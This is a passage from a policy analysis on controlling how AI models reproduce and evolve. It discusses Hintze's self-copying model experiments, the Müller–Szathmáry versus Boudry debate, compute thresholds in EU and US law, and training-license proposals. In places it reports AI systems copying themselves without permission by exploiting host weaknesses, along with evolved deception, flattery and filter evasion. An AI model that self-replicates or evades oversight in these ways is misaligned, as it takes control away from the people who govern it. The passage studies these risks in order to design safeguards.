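A second group of experiments used the weights as the genome. Each parent copied its weights into the child with a few random changes. Hintze ran 400 populations of 100 models, at four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The models started out getting half the block game's trials right and reached only 57 to 60 percent on average. At the highest mutation rate most populations died out, because random changes to the weights usually broke the ability to reproduce before they improved anything else. Twelve populations avoided this by evolving a fault that switched mutation off, after which they copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. When Hintze gave identical copies a fitness of zero, all 80 populations he tried died out.

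The parent in the last experiment was a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Hintze had it write samples of text, then trained a child with random starting weights to match its predictions on them. After training on 2 billion fragments of text, compared with about 36 trillion for the parent, the child had recovered about a third of the parent's margin over chance on standard tests. It copied the genome far better than the parent's knowledge, and it lost most on text unlike the parent's samples. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at 41 percent of the parent's margin, but a straight line, which would not level off, fits equally well.

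Making this child model took about two days on a rented processor or three on a high-end consumer graphics card. Training a hundred children on five times as much text would take one such card about four and a half years. Hintze concludes that evolving a population of good copies this way is not feasible for now, though he thinks cheaper hardware and better algorithms might change that. He measured only one generation, and the child learned from whatever the parent wrote unprompted. A company that distills a rival's model can choose its questions and start with a model that is already capable, so its copy may lose much less of the original's ability.

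Hintze did not test copying the weights and then fine-tuning the copy on data that the lineage also inherits and varies. He calls this "Lamarckian self-modification", after the biological term for the inheritance of acquired traits. People do the same thing, without the inherited data, whenever they fine-tune a downloaded model. Hintze's results suggest that large models will not soon evolve unaided through random errors, but they don't show whether models could evolve through this kind of fine-tuning, which matters most for licensing. The work also needs replication, because a commercial AI model wrote the code and ran every experiment before Hintze checked the results, and several of the results come from a single lineage.

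### Breeders, ecosystems and the argument over domestication

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple systems.

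The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* gives the example of Tierra, a digital world from more than thirty years ago in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Parasites appeared that skipped the resource-intensive parts of copying and took what they needed from neighboring programs. The neighbors evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared.

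Müller and his coauthors propose gating replication, for instance by requiring a person to approve any step by which an AI system deploys itself. They also propose treating model variants as genetic material, which would extend controls on heredity to adapters, fine-tuned models and merges. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the main recommendation as centralized human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". Sequestration is less strict, and a rule modeled on it could allow a good deal of copying and fine-tuning outside the licensed line.

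The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine* that market competition alone is no reason to expect selfish AI. According to the abstract, which appears in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. AI developers select for traits they want, which can include docility and obedience, as breeders did with farm animals.

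Müller and his coauthors gave two main replies to this in their PNAS paper. The first is that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and human control depends on the gap in ability between people and the systems they manage. The second is that when open weights are easy to copy and modify, and thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors choose what to keep, the result "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

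In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, often without any plan, produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds. If some users breed AI for fraud or hacking, the harm comes from their intentions, not from blind selection. He also points out that chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

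The chess example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an AI agent may be able to run code and rent servers. The point about many breeders is stronger, but it is less useful to someone drafting a rule than to Boudry. Nobody in a crowd of users is responsible for what the whole AI population becomes, whether or not the crowd counts as a breeder. A sequestration rule doesn't need to settle whether the users' choices are truly Darwinian, because it would keep whatever they select out of the next frontier model either way.

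Boudry condensed his case into a letter to PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defended theirs in *Reply to Boudry*. They wrote that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behavior, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They cited reports of AI systems copying themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. They also invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm.

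In *What Does AI Want?*, his answer to their reply, Boudry objects that the principle ignores the harm of doing without a technology. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution.

By this stage the two sides agreed on more than the tone suggests. Boudry accepts that AI reproducing in the wild would be dangerous, and thinks an escape is likely at some point, through accident or malice. He grants that developers will probably select systems whose workings they don't understand, though he adds that dog breeders have always done the same. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Müller and colleagues concede that the self-copying seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution". The two sides still disagree about how close the danger is. Hintze's weight-copying populations failed, which gives Boudry some support on that point,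 but only for evolution by random change.

Both sides support a ban on AI agents copying themselves, but it would have to be a separate provision. An agent that copies itself exactly from server to server does not found a new generation of frontier models. It could therefore spread widely without entering the protected line, as a transmissible cancer does.

A drafter would also need a way to tell when a breeder scenario is turning into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest asking "Can this system become a lineage?" about any deployment. They would check whether it can start new copies of itself, whether changes persist in those copies, what produces the changes, what rewards some copies over others, and what outside resources it can access. An agent that rewrites its own tools, saves them and rents servers has nearly all of these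 features, while a hosted chatbot that forgets each conversation has few of them.

### A barrier that the law has to supply

Explicit comparisons between AI rules and the germline are rare, but *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proposes limits on populations of AI agents based on the ways multicellular organisms restrict which cells reproduce. The comparison has to account for a basic mismatch, since animals have a barrier between what the body acquires and what offspring inherit, while AI has none.

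Tanghe (2021), in *Weismann's Barrier and Crick's Barrier Still Preclude Two Kinds of Lamarckism*, distinguishes two obstacles to inheriting acquired traits, Weismann's barrier and Crick's barrier. The second is named after Francis Crick, who held that cells do not translate a protein's sequence back into DNA. AI developers face neither obstacle. Training turns a model's performance directly into changes in its weights, and a developer can then use the changed model as the parent of the next one.

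A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose a lineage's behavior differs from what its environment rewards by a gap *G*. In each generation, learning closes a fraction *a* of the gap, and offspring inherit a fraction *h* of that improvement. After *n* generations, the inherited gap is

*G*(*n*) = *G*(0) × (1 − *ah*)^*n*

If learning closes half the gap in each lifetime and offspring inherit all of the improvement, only 6 percent of the original gap remains after four generations. If they inherit half of the improvement, 32 percent remains. If they inherit none, every generation starts with the full gap, and only selection can reduce it. This example simplifies the process in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, where a lineage may learn only partly and pass on only some of what it learns.

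Early germline sequestration keeps *h* at or near zero for changes in the body's DNA. For AI, the developer chooses *h*, which can be anything up to one. A mutant cell with a mild advantage may need more than a hundred divisions to take over a tissue, but a fine-tuned model can pass on a new behavior in one step. This speed is an advantage when the environment rewards accuracy and honesty, but the lineage acquires flattery or filter evasion just as quickly when the environment rewards those.

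The law would therefore have to set *h* to zero on the path from deployed models and their derivatives into frontier training. License holders could still build each model from the previous one if they started from a copy they had set aside before release.

A strict rule would sometimes block improvements that everyone wants. Suppose a developer finds that its deployed model gives dangerous medical advice and fine-tunes it to stop. The next generation could not inherit the corrected weights. The developer would have to repeat the correction on the copy it had set aside, using data it had reviewed. This takes more work, but it keeps anything else the deployed model picked up out of the next generation.

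Biology has a loose parallel in the Baldwin effect. As *Instrumental succession* explains, a learned behavior can give an advantage to animals whose genes help them learn it faster, so over many generations the behavior becomes more instinctive. The learning never enters the DNA. A developer that notices a useful trait in a deployed model and rebuilds it in the licensed line does something similar. Customers' preferences can still influence the next generation this way, but only if somebody decides to act on them. The warning from Müller and colleagues applies here too, since a reviewer who sees only good behavior may rebuild a fault along with it.

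The definition also has to cover frontier models that someone makes without a conventional training run, by merging or by editing weights directly. A first draft could read:

*A person founds a new generation by producing a frontier model through training, merging or any other change to weights. Only a license holder may do so. No one may use for this purpose the weights of a deployed model as changed after release, or the weights of any derivative made from it.*

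Under this wording, the hospital could keep fine-tuning its note-taking model as long as the result stayed below whatever threshold the law set for frontier models. Even a licensed company would break the rule if it merged several popular derivatives into a new frontier model. The rule would still need a separate clause about outputs to cover distillation.

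## Drawing the line between licensed training and free modification

The draft rule lets a hospital fine-tune its note-taking model if the result stays below the law's threshold for frontier models. A hospital that starts from a downloaded frontier model cannot meet this condition.

Much of the difficulty in drafting a threshold comes from choosing whether to count total or added computation. Suppose a developer trained the downloaded model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for a trillion weights and 50 trillion fragments of text. The hospital fine-tunes it on 10 million fragments of patient notes, which takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a five-millionth as much. If the law counts the total, the hospital is over a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP from the start. Counting only the hospital's own computation would exempt it, but would also exempt a group of companies that reach the frontier through a series of moderate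 additions.

### How existing laws treat a changed model

The European Union, California and New York already have laws on the most capable models. These laws require developers to assess risks, publish documents or report incidents, but none requires a license or other official approval before a training run starts. Their definitions are still useful because lawmakers had to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

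The EU's AI Act sorts models mainly by training compute. The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines providers general purpose AI models* treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce large-scale dangers. The Act also recognizes that companies fine-tune existing models into new ones. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* points out, however, that the Act doesn't specify when those companies take on a provider's duties.

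Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that officials judge this case by case, but will generally presume a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* (The Stack) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened".

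For the model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the one-third test leaves modifications below 10²⁶ free. A company could spend 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on changing the model without triggering the presumption, although a new model trained with an eighth of that would presumptively carry systemic risk. The allowance grows with the parent's training compute, so the most powerful models leave the most room for unregulated modification. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* describes a fallback for companies that don't know that figure and can't estimate it. If the parent carries systemic risk, they use a third of 10²⁵, which in this example is a thirtieth of the usual threshold.

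A company that crosses the line usually has to document only its own modification. But if the parent model carries systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

The test applies only to anyone other than the model's original provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything the original provider does to its model after the main training run is part of the same model's life cycle and never produces a new model. A sequestration rule can't adopt that principle, because it would let a license holder retrain a deployed model in response to its users for years without the result ever counting as a new generation.

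California first tried fixed thresholds in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Foley's *California Dreamin* (2024), which discusses a July 2024 draft, reports that copies with less fine-tuning counted as "covered model derivatives". The draft barred developers from releasing either kind for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A sequestration rule needs a similar distinction between derivatives and new models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and then, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025),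 convened a working group to design a replacement policy.

The law that followed, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts computation from the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training with rewards for good answers) or other material modification. On a literal reading, the hospital's model is therefore a frontier model. But the law's duties apply to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained or started to train such a model and who has used, or intends to use, that much computation. The hospital used almost none, so the duties probably don't apply to it.

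New York's RAISE Act at first went further, and included distillation. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if its training cost more than $5 million. The clause had large gaps:

- The student had to be smaller than its teacher, and the developer had to use supervised learning, so a student of equal size fell outside the definition.
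- The teacher had to qualify through its own training compute. A student's student was therefore exempt.
- The Act's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A newcomer that spent $6 million on a distilled copy had no duties at all.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of New York's frontier AI law on March 27, 2026. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, reports that the amendment removed the distillation clause and adopted California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

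New York has a requirement that resembles a license. From January 1, 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The law (New York State Senate, 2026) requires the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, plus a share of the regulator's costs, and sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file. It does not let the regulator reject a filing because the planned training looks dangerous.

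The table applies these rules to an outsider who downloads the 3 × 10²⁶ model and continues training it.

| Computation the outsider adds | EU one-third test | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No new provider presumed | Derivative | Probably no duties |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No new provider presumed | New covered model if it cost over $10 million | Probably no duties |
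| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | New provider presumed | New covered model if it cost over $10 million | Outsider becomes a frontier developer |

The laws differ on the middle row, where the outsider adds a sixth of the original compute. This case is also the hardest for a sequestration rule, because the added compute is small compared with the parent model's training but far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

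### Computation, capability or company size

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and lists what the department should consider. Three of these considerations would help anyone choosing a threshold. Developers should be able to tell before training whether the law applies to them, the answer should be simple to work out, and people outside the company should be able to verify it.

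Training compute does well on all three. A developer knows how much it plans to use before training starts, and the European Commission (2025) guidelines include an annex with two ways of estimating the total. The architecture-based approach uses the design of the model and the amount of training data. The hardware-based approach uses the number of chips, their sustained speed and how long they run, so 50,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 100 days perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. If the two estimates differ widely, an inspector can ask what else the chips were doing. The weakness of training compute is that it measures the effort put into a model, and developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute.

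A capability threshold looks at the result itself. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show one way to build it. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and fitted the formula

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α describes how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. A drafter could use this kind of scale to define "near the frontier" as, say, within 0.55 units of the best existing model.

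The score is available only after training, but a license has to be granted before it. A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse on one that uses images. Scores depend on the instructions, tools and computation that testers give the model, and a developer who wants to avoid licensing has a reason to aim for a low score. Existing law mostly leaves this problem to companies. SB 53 requires large developers to set their own capability thresholds and describe them in a published safety framework.

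The hospital's model would fail a test of total capability for the same reason it fails a test of total computation. A capability threshold for modified models should therefore apply to the gain over the parent model. Small gains will be hard to tell from noise, so the authority would have to set a margin and repeat the tests.

Company size is the easiest threshold to check. An earlier draft of SB 53 added a revenue test of $100 million to the compute test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said this was meant to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The final law raised the revenue threshold to $500 million a year, counting affiliates. New York originally tested spending on frontier training, but the amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure.

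Revenue is a poor indicator of who can found a new line of models, because a startup may have billions of dollars from investors and no sales. Under SB 53, such a company still has to publish basic facts about its frontier models and report serious incidents, but it does not need a safety framework. A licensing rule could similarly use compute and capability to determine who needs a license, and company size to determine the fee and the amount of paperwork.

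### How fast a fixed threshold ages

If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach will take 10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ after *t* years. The table uses three published estimates of *r*.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
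| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 months |

At the middle rate, a developer in 2028 could match a model that needed a license in 2026 using about 3 percent of the computation, and a threshold still fixed at 10²⁶ would not apply to the new model.

The middle rate comes from Ho and colleagues. They assumed that capability *C* rises with the logarithm of training compute *F*, as *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, which is about 6.

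The estimate depends heavily on *k*, and only three families of Meta's Llama models had enough data. The first two gave yearly savings factors of 5 and 4, and the third gave 20. Accounting for the uncertainty within each family, Ho and colleagues put the range at 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean no savings, so the threshold wouldn't become outdated.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the other two rates. It cites an earlier paper by Ho and others for the figure of 3, which covers 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training. Its own analysis covers 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages. For each of several capability levels, it tracked the least computation any model had needed to reach that level. The median saving was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave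 more weight to the levels the author trusted most was 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold saving for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

MIRI measured "catch-up" progress, meaning how little computation later developers need to reach a level that someone else has already reached. This is the right quantity for a licensing threshold, but MIRI's method is fragile. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that such trend lines often rest on a handful of models and have occasionally produced absurd rates, such as 30,000 times a year. Its own best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three sources that put the rate at roughly 3 or 4. The rate may also depend on scale. In an experiment Epoch AI describes, a newer model design reduced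 the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so a figure measured on small models may not hold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

This uncertainty rules out a formula that lowers the threshold automatically. If the computation needed falls by a factor of 2 each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ should drop to 2.5 × 10²⁵ after two years. If it falls by a factor of 200, the threshold should drop to 2.5 × 10²¹. An authority would do better to adjust the figure whenever it sees a model reach the reference capability with less computation. SB 1047 would have let a state board reset the compute thresholds from 2027, according to the National Law Review. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. If the computation needed falls sixfold each year, the threshold will be six times too high by the time of a yearly review, or about 2.4 times too high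 if reviews happen every six months.

Part of the saving in training compute may come from the licensed models themselves. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of it, including text written by other models. In an early case of distillation, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. If unlicensed developers catch up by training on the outputs of frontier models, a rule that limits this would also keep the threshold from going out of date as quickly. But distillation can't be the whole explanation, since Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and still found that compute requirements fell rapidly.

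The drafter also has to decide what the threshold is for. If the aim is to control the leading models, the threshold should rise as those models use more computation. If the aim is to control a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as that ability requires less computation. SB 53 targets the leading models. Its preamble acknowledges that smaller developers behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and leaves them to future legislation. A sequestration rule mainly needs the first aim, because it governs the succession of frontier models. The drafter should then state openly that a dangerous model that required a license in 2026 may be legal to build without one in 2028 unless another law forbids it.

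### Runs that are split, extended or spread out

A developer who wants to avoid a license can divide the work. Suppose several companies take turns, each adding just under a third of all the computation used on the model so far. The total grows by a factor of about 4/3 at each step and is almost ten times the original after eight steps. If the law fixes the allowance at a third of the first model's compute, the same growth takes 27 steps. A law that allows "a third of the original model" should therefore define which model is the original.

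Adding up every modification since the last licensed model, whoever made it, closes the gap. But the hospital could again need a license, this time because its small change happened to push the total over the threshold. An exemption for anyone who contributes less than, say, one percent of the threshold would protect it. SB 53's phrase "intends to use" also helps, because a developer who plans four stages comes under the law at the first one. Companies that coordinate should count as a single developer, and New York's definition of a person already includes a group "acting in concert".

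Companies can also divide a run in parallel. Five teams might each specialize a copy of the same parent model and then merge the results. The rule should add up the computation used to train all the merged models, counting the shared parent's only once. Splitting a run does less to defeat a capability test, which measures the finished model regardless of how many companies built it. A revenue test like SB 53's is easy to defeat because it combines the revenue only of companies under common control.

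Heavy reinforcement learning raises a different difficulty, because much of the computation can go into generating text rather than training on it. The model writes many attempted answers, a program or another model scores them, and training then favors the better ones. Generating each fragment of text takes roughly two operations per weight, compared with six for training on it. Suppose the trillion-weight model writes 10 trillion fragments and the developer trains on the best tenth. Generation takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training takes 6 × 10²⁴. A developer that reported only the training would stay below a threshold of 10²⁵, although generation and training together used 2.6 times the threshold. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning but does not specify whether that includes generating the attempts. A licensing rule should count both generating and scoring them.

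Reinforcement learning can also produce large gains for the computation it uses. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a "reasoning" model, which developers train, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem before answering. An outsider who trained a downloaded model this way might make it much more capable while staying well within the one-third test. Epoch AI says there is too little public data on the computation used after the first stage of training to establish a reliable trend. The authority therefore has little basis for a separate reinforcement-learning threshold, and should require developers to report the figures and test their models again after each long stage. Company size is a poor safeguard, because a firm that starts from someone else's weights needs far less money.

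In distributed training, computers at several sites each hold all or part of the model and work on different data. They exchange their weight changes to keep the copies synchronized. A thousand sites that contribute 10²³ FLOP each can together train a model using 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold applied to each data center or cloud customer would not cover the run. The law should define a run by the weights it produces and count the computation at every site toward the threshold.

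A licensing rule also has to name someone responsible when several parties train a model together. Freshfields reports that when a consortium develops a model, the EU guidelines usually treat its coordinator as the provider, and sometimes the consortium itself. SB 53 covers anyone who "initiated" the training, which could include a person who recruits volunteers and combines their results. New York's law applies to models developed "in whole or in part" in the state, so a single site there may be enough. These provisions settle who is liable, but an authority may struggle to detect a run whose parts all look small. A capability test can identify such a model only after it is finished, when a thousand participants may already have copies.

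### A second draft of the threshold

A revised clause could combine added computation with a capability test:

*A person needs a training license before producing a model by training, merging or any other change to weights if either condition holds:*

*(a) The computation added since the last licensed model, or since random starting weights if there is none, will exceed the current threshold, and the person will contribute more than one percent of that threshold.*

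*(b) The person expects the model to be near the frontier and to exceed its strongest parent by more than the permitted margin on the authority's tests.*

*Computation includes writing and scoring training examples, at every site. People acting in concert count as one person.*

With the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, the exemption covers anyone who adds less than 10²³. The hospital's fine-tuning uses less than a thousandth of that. A company that adds 2 × 10²⁴ after others have added 9 × 10²⁴ needs a license because the total passes the threshold. Uncoordinated developers could still pass the threshold through more than a hundred exempt additions, and condition (b) would apply only if one of them expected a large gain. The authority should therefore be able to test a widely copied derivative itself and require a license for any further training of it.

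A model modified in a way that needs no license is still a derivative. The ban on building frontier models from derivatives therefore applies to the hospital's model, no matter how little computation the hospital used to modify it.

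## Deciding who may hold a training license

A threshold determines when a developer needs a license. The law must also specify who can get one, on what terms, and how they can lose it. No country appears to require a license for AI training yet, so drafters have to work from proposals and the weaker rules already in force.

### How a license differs from registration, notification and audit

Under a licensing law, nobody may train a frontier model until an authority agrees, and the applicant has to show that it meets the conditions. A company subject only to registration, notification or audits can start training without waiting for an answer. Under registration, companies tell the authority that they train frontier models. Under notification, they tell it about a particular model or training run. In an audit, an inspector compares what a company does with a standard, usually once the work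 is under way.

| Rule | What the developer does | What the authority can do about a dangerous plan |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Gives its name, owners and contacts | Nothing, because it never sees the plan |
| Notification | Describes a model or run | Ask questions, if the notice arrives in time |
| Audit | Opens its records and systems | Report or penalize a breach after finding one |
| License | Applies and waits | Refuse, or approve with conditions |

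Under a sequestration rule, the timing of the decision matters more than the size of the penalty. If auditors discover in March that a company trained a frontier model from forbidden weights in January, the model already exists and copies may have left the company.

The authority can also withdraw a license. Doing so prevents further training runs but does not affect the weights a company already holds, and a developer that lost its license for poor security is unlikely to protect them well. The law should therefore specify whether the company must delete those weights, transfer them to another license holder or keep them under supervision.

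Permission can cover a company (like a bank charter), a single project (like a building permit), or a finished product (like a drug approval). A sequestration rule requires all three. The company needs permission because it has to keep its reserved weights secure for years, and each training run needs permission because it may start from different parent models. The finished model then needs approval before anyone trains a successor from it.

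### Licensing proposals since 2023

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other kinds of regulation seem inadequate. They thought licensing the systems of that time might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They distinguished a deployment license, which permits a developer to release a model widely, from a development license, which permits a developer to build one. Deployment licenses are closer to what other high-risk industries use, but they come too late if someone steals or leaks the model before release, so they suggested development licenses as a possible complement.

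Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had made a similar suggestion to a US Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. According to Cheddar, he proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away". SiliconANGLE (2023) reports a looser proposal from the same hearing, a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above some level of sophistication. Altman also wanted companies to test models internally and externally before release and to publish the results. Several senators from both parties supported a new federal agency, as the law firm Pillsbury noted. In testimony that *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes, Jason Matheny, who headed the research organization RAND, also called for a licensing regime and for guarantees of security before deployment.

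On September 8, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released an outline for legislation that would have an independent oversight body run a licensing system (summarized by Inside Privacy). The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* says companies would have to apply for a license to develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. According to *Certified Safe*, license holders would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents, and the oversight body could audit applicants. People harmed by AI companies could also sue them, according to *Oversight of AI* by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

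The outline did not become law. Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Altman was asking Congress for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Hawley's bill S. 2938, from September 2025, was narrower than the 2023 outline. According to the text on congress.wiki, a developer must give a federal evaluation program details of an advanced system's training and design, and may not deploy the system without complying. Violations carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. Because the prohibition covers deployment, a developer could still train the model first.

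Some bills from 2026 would have AI developers audited, while others would require them to apply for a license. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft under which licensed auditors would inspect large frontier developers every six months. The auditors would have full access to company records, staff and systems (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The draft's safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, which would require licenses for the inspectors but not for the developers. However, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft, which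 would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

The bill closest to a training license is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most kinds of thinking, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to develop or sell such systems, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

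In addition to getting a charter, companies would submit plans for their models before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, adds that the secretary would have complete access to a developer's digital and physical infrastructure and could adjust the definition of "advanced" AI as the technology changes.

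Two provisions of Sanders and Casar's bill resemble parts of a sequestration rule. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified" to reach human-level performance or better, so an examiner would have to consider a model's possible derivatives as well as the model itself. Roll Call also reports that the bill bans systems with certain warning signs, including the capacity to modify their own functions. A sequestration license would also have to limit which weights a chartered company may start from.

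The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won the midterm elections, and Wilkins reported on November 11 that the bill was gaining support, though moderate Democrats had not committed to it. President Donald Trump, who has resisted such oversight, could still veto it.

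### What the law requires now

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the systemic-risk threshold. They may therefore give notice before training, but they don't have to wait for approval.

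California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws; the Illinois law is SB 315. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the US federal package would take over regulation of frontier safety from all three states. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November.

California lawmakers have also considered ways to organize inspection. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers have a defense against some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Registering auditors can improve inspections, but a sequestration rule would still need someone with the power to refuse a training run.

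Federal arrangements are voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions an executive order from June 2026 that lets frontier developers share models with the government before release. On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed a legally nonbinding accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

China comes closer to licensing, but at release rather than training. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and an algorithm filing before a company offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, the company needs the regulator's agreement to launch. The rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so a developer can train a model without this permission.

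### From application to withdrawal

A drafter could combine these proposals into a procedure with six steps.

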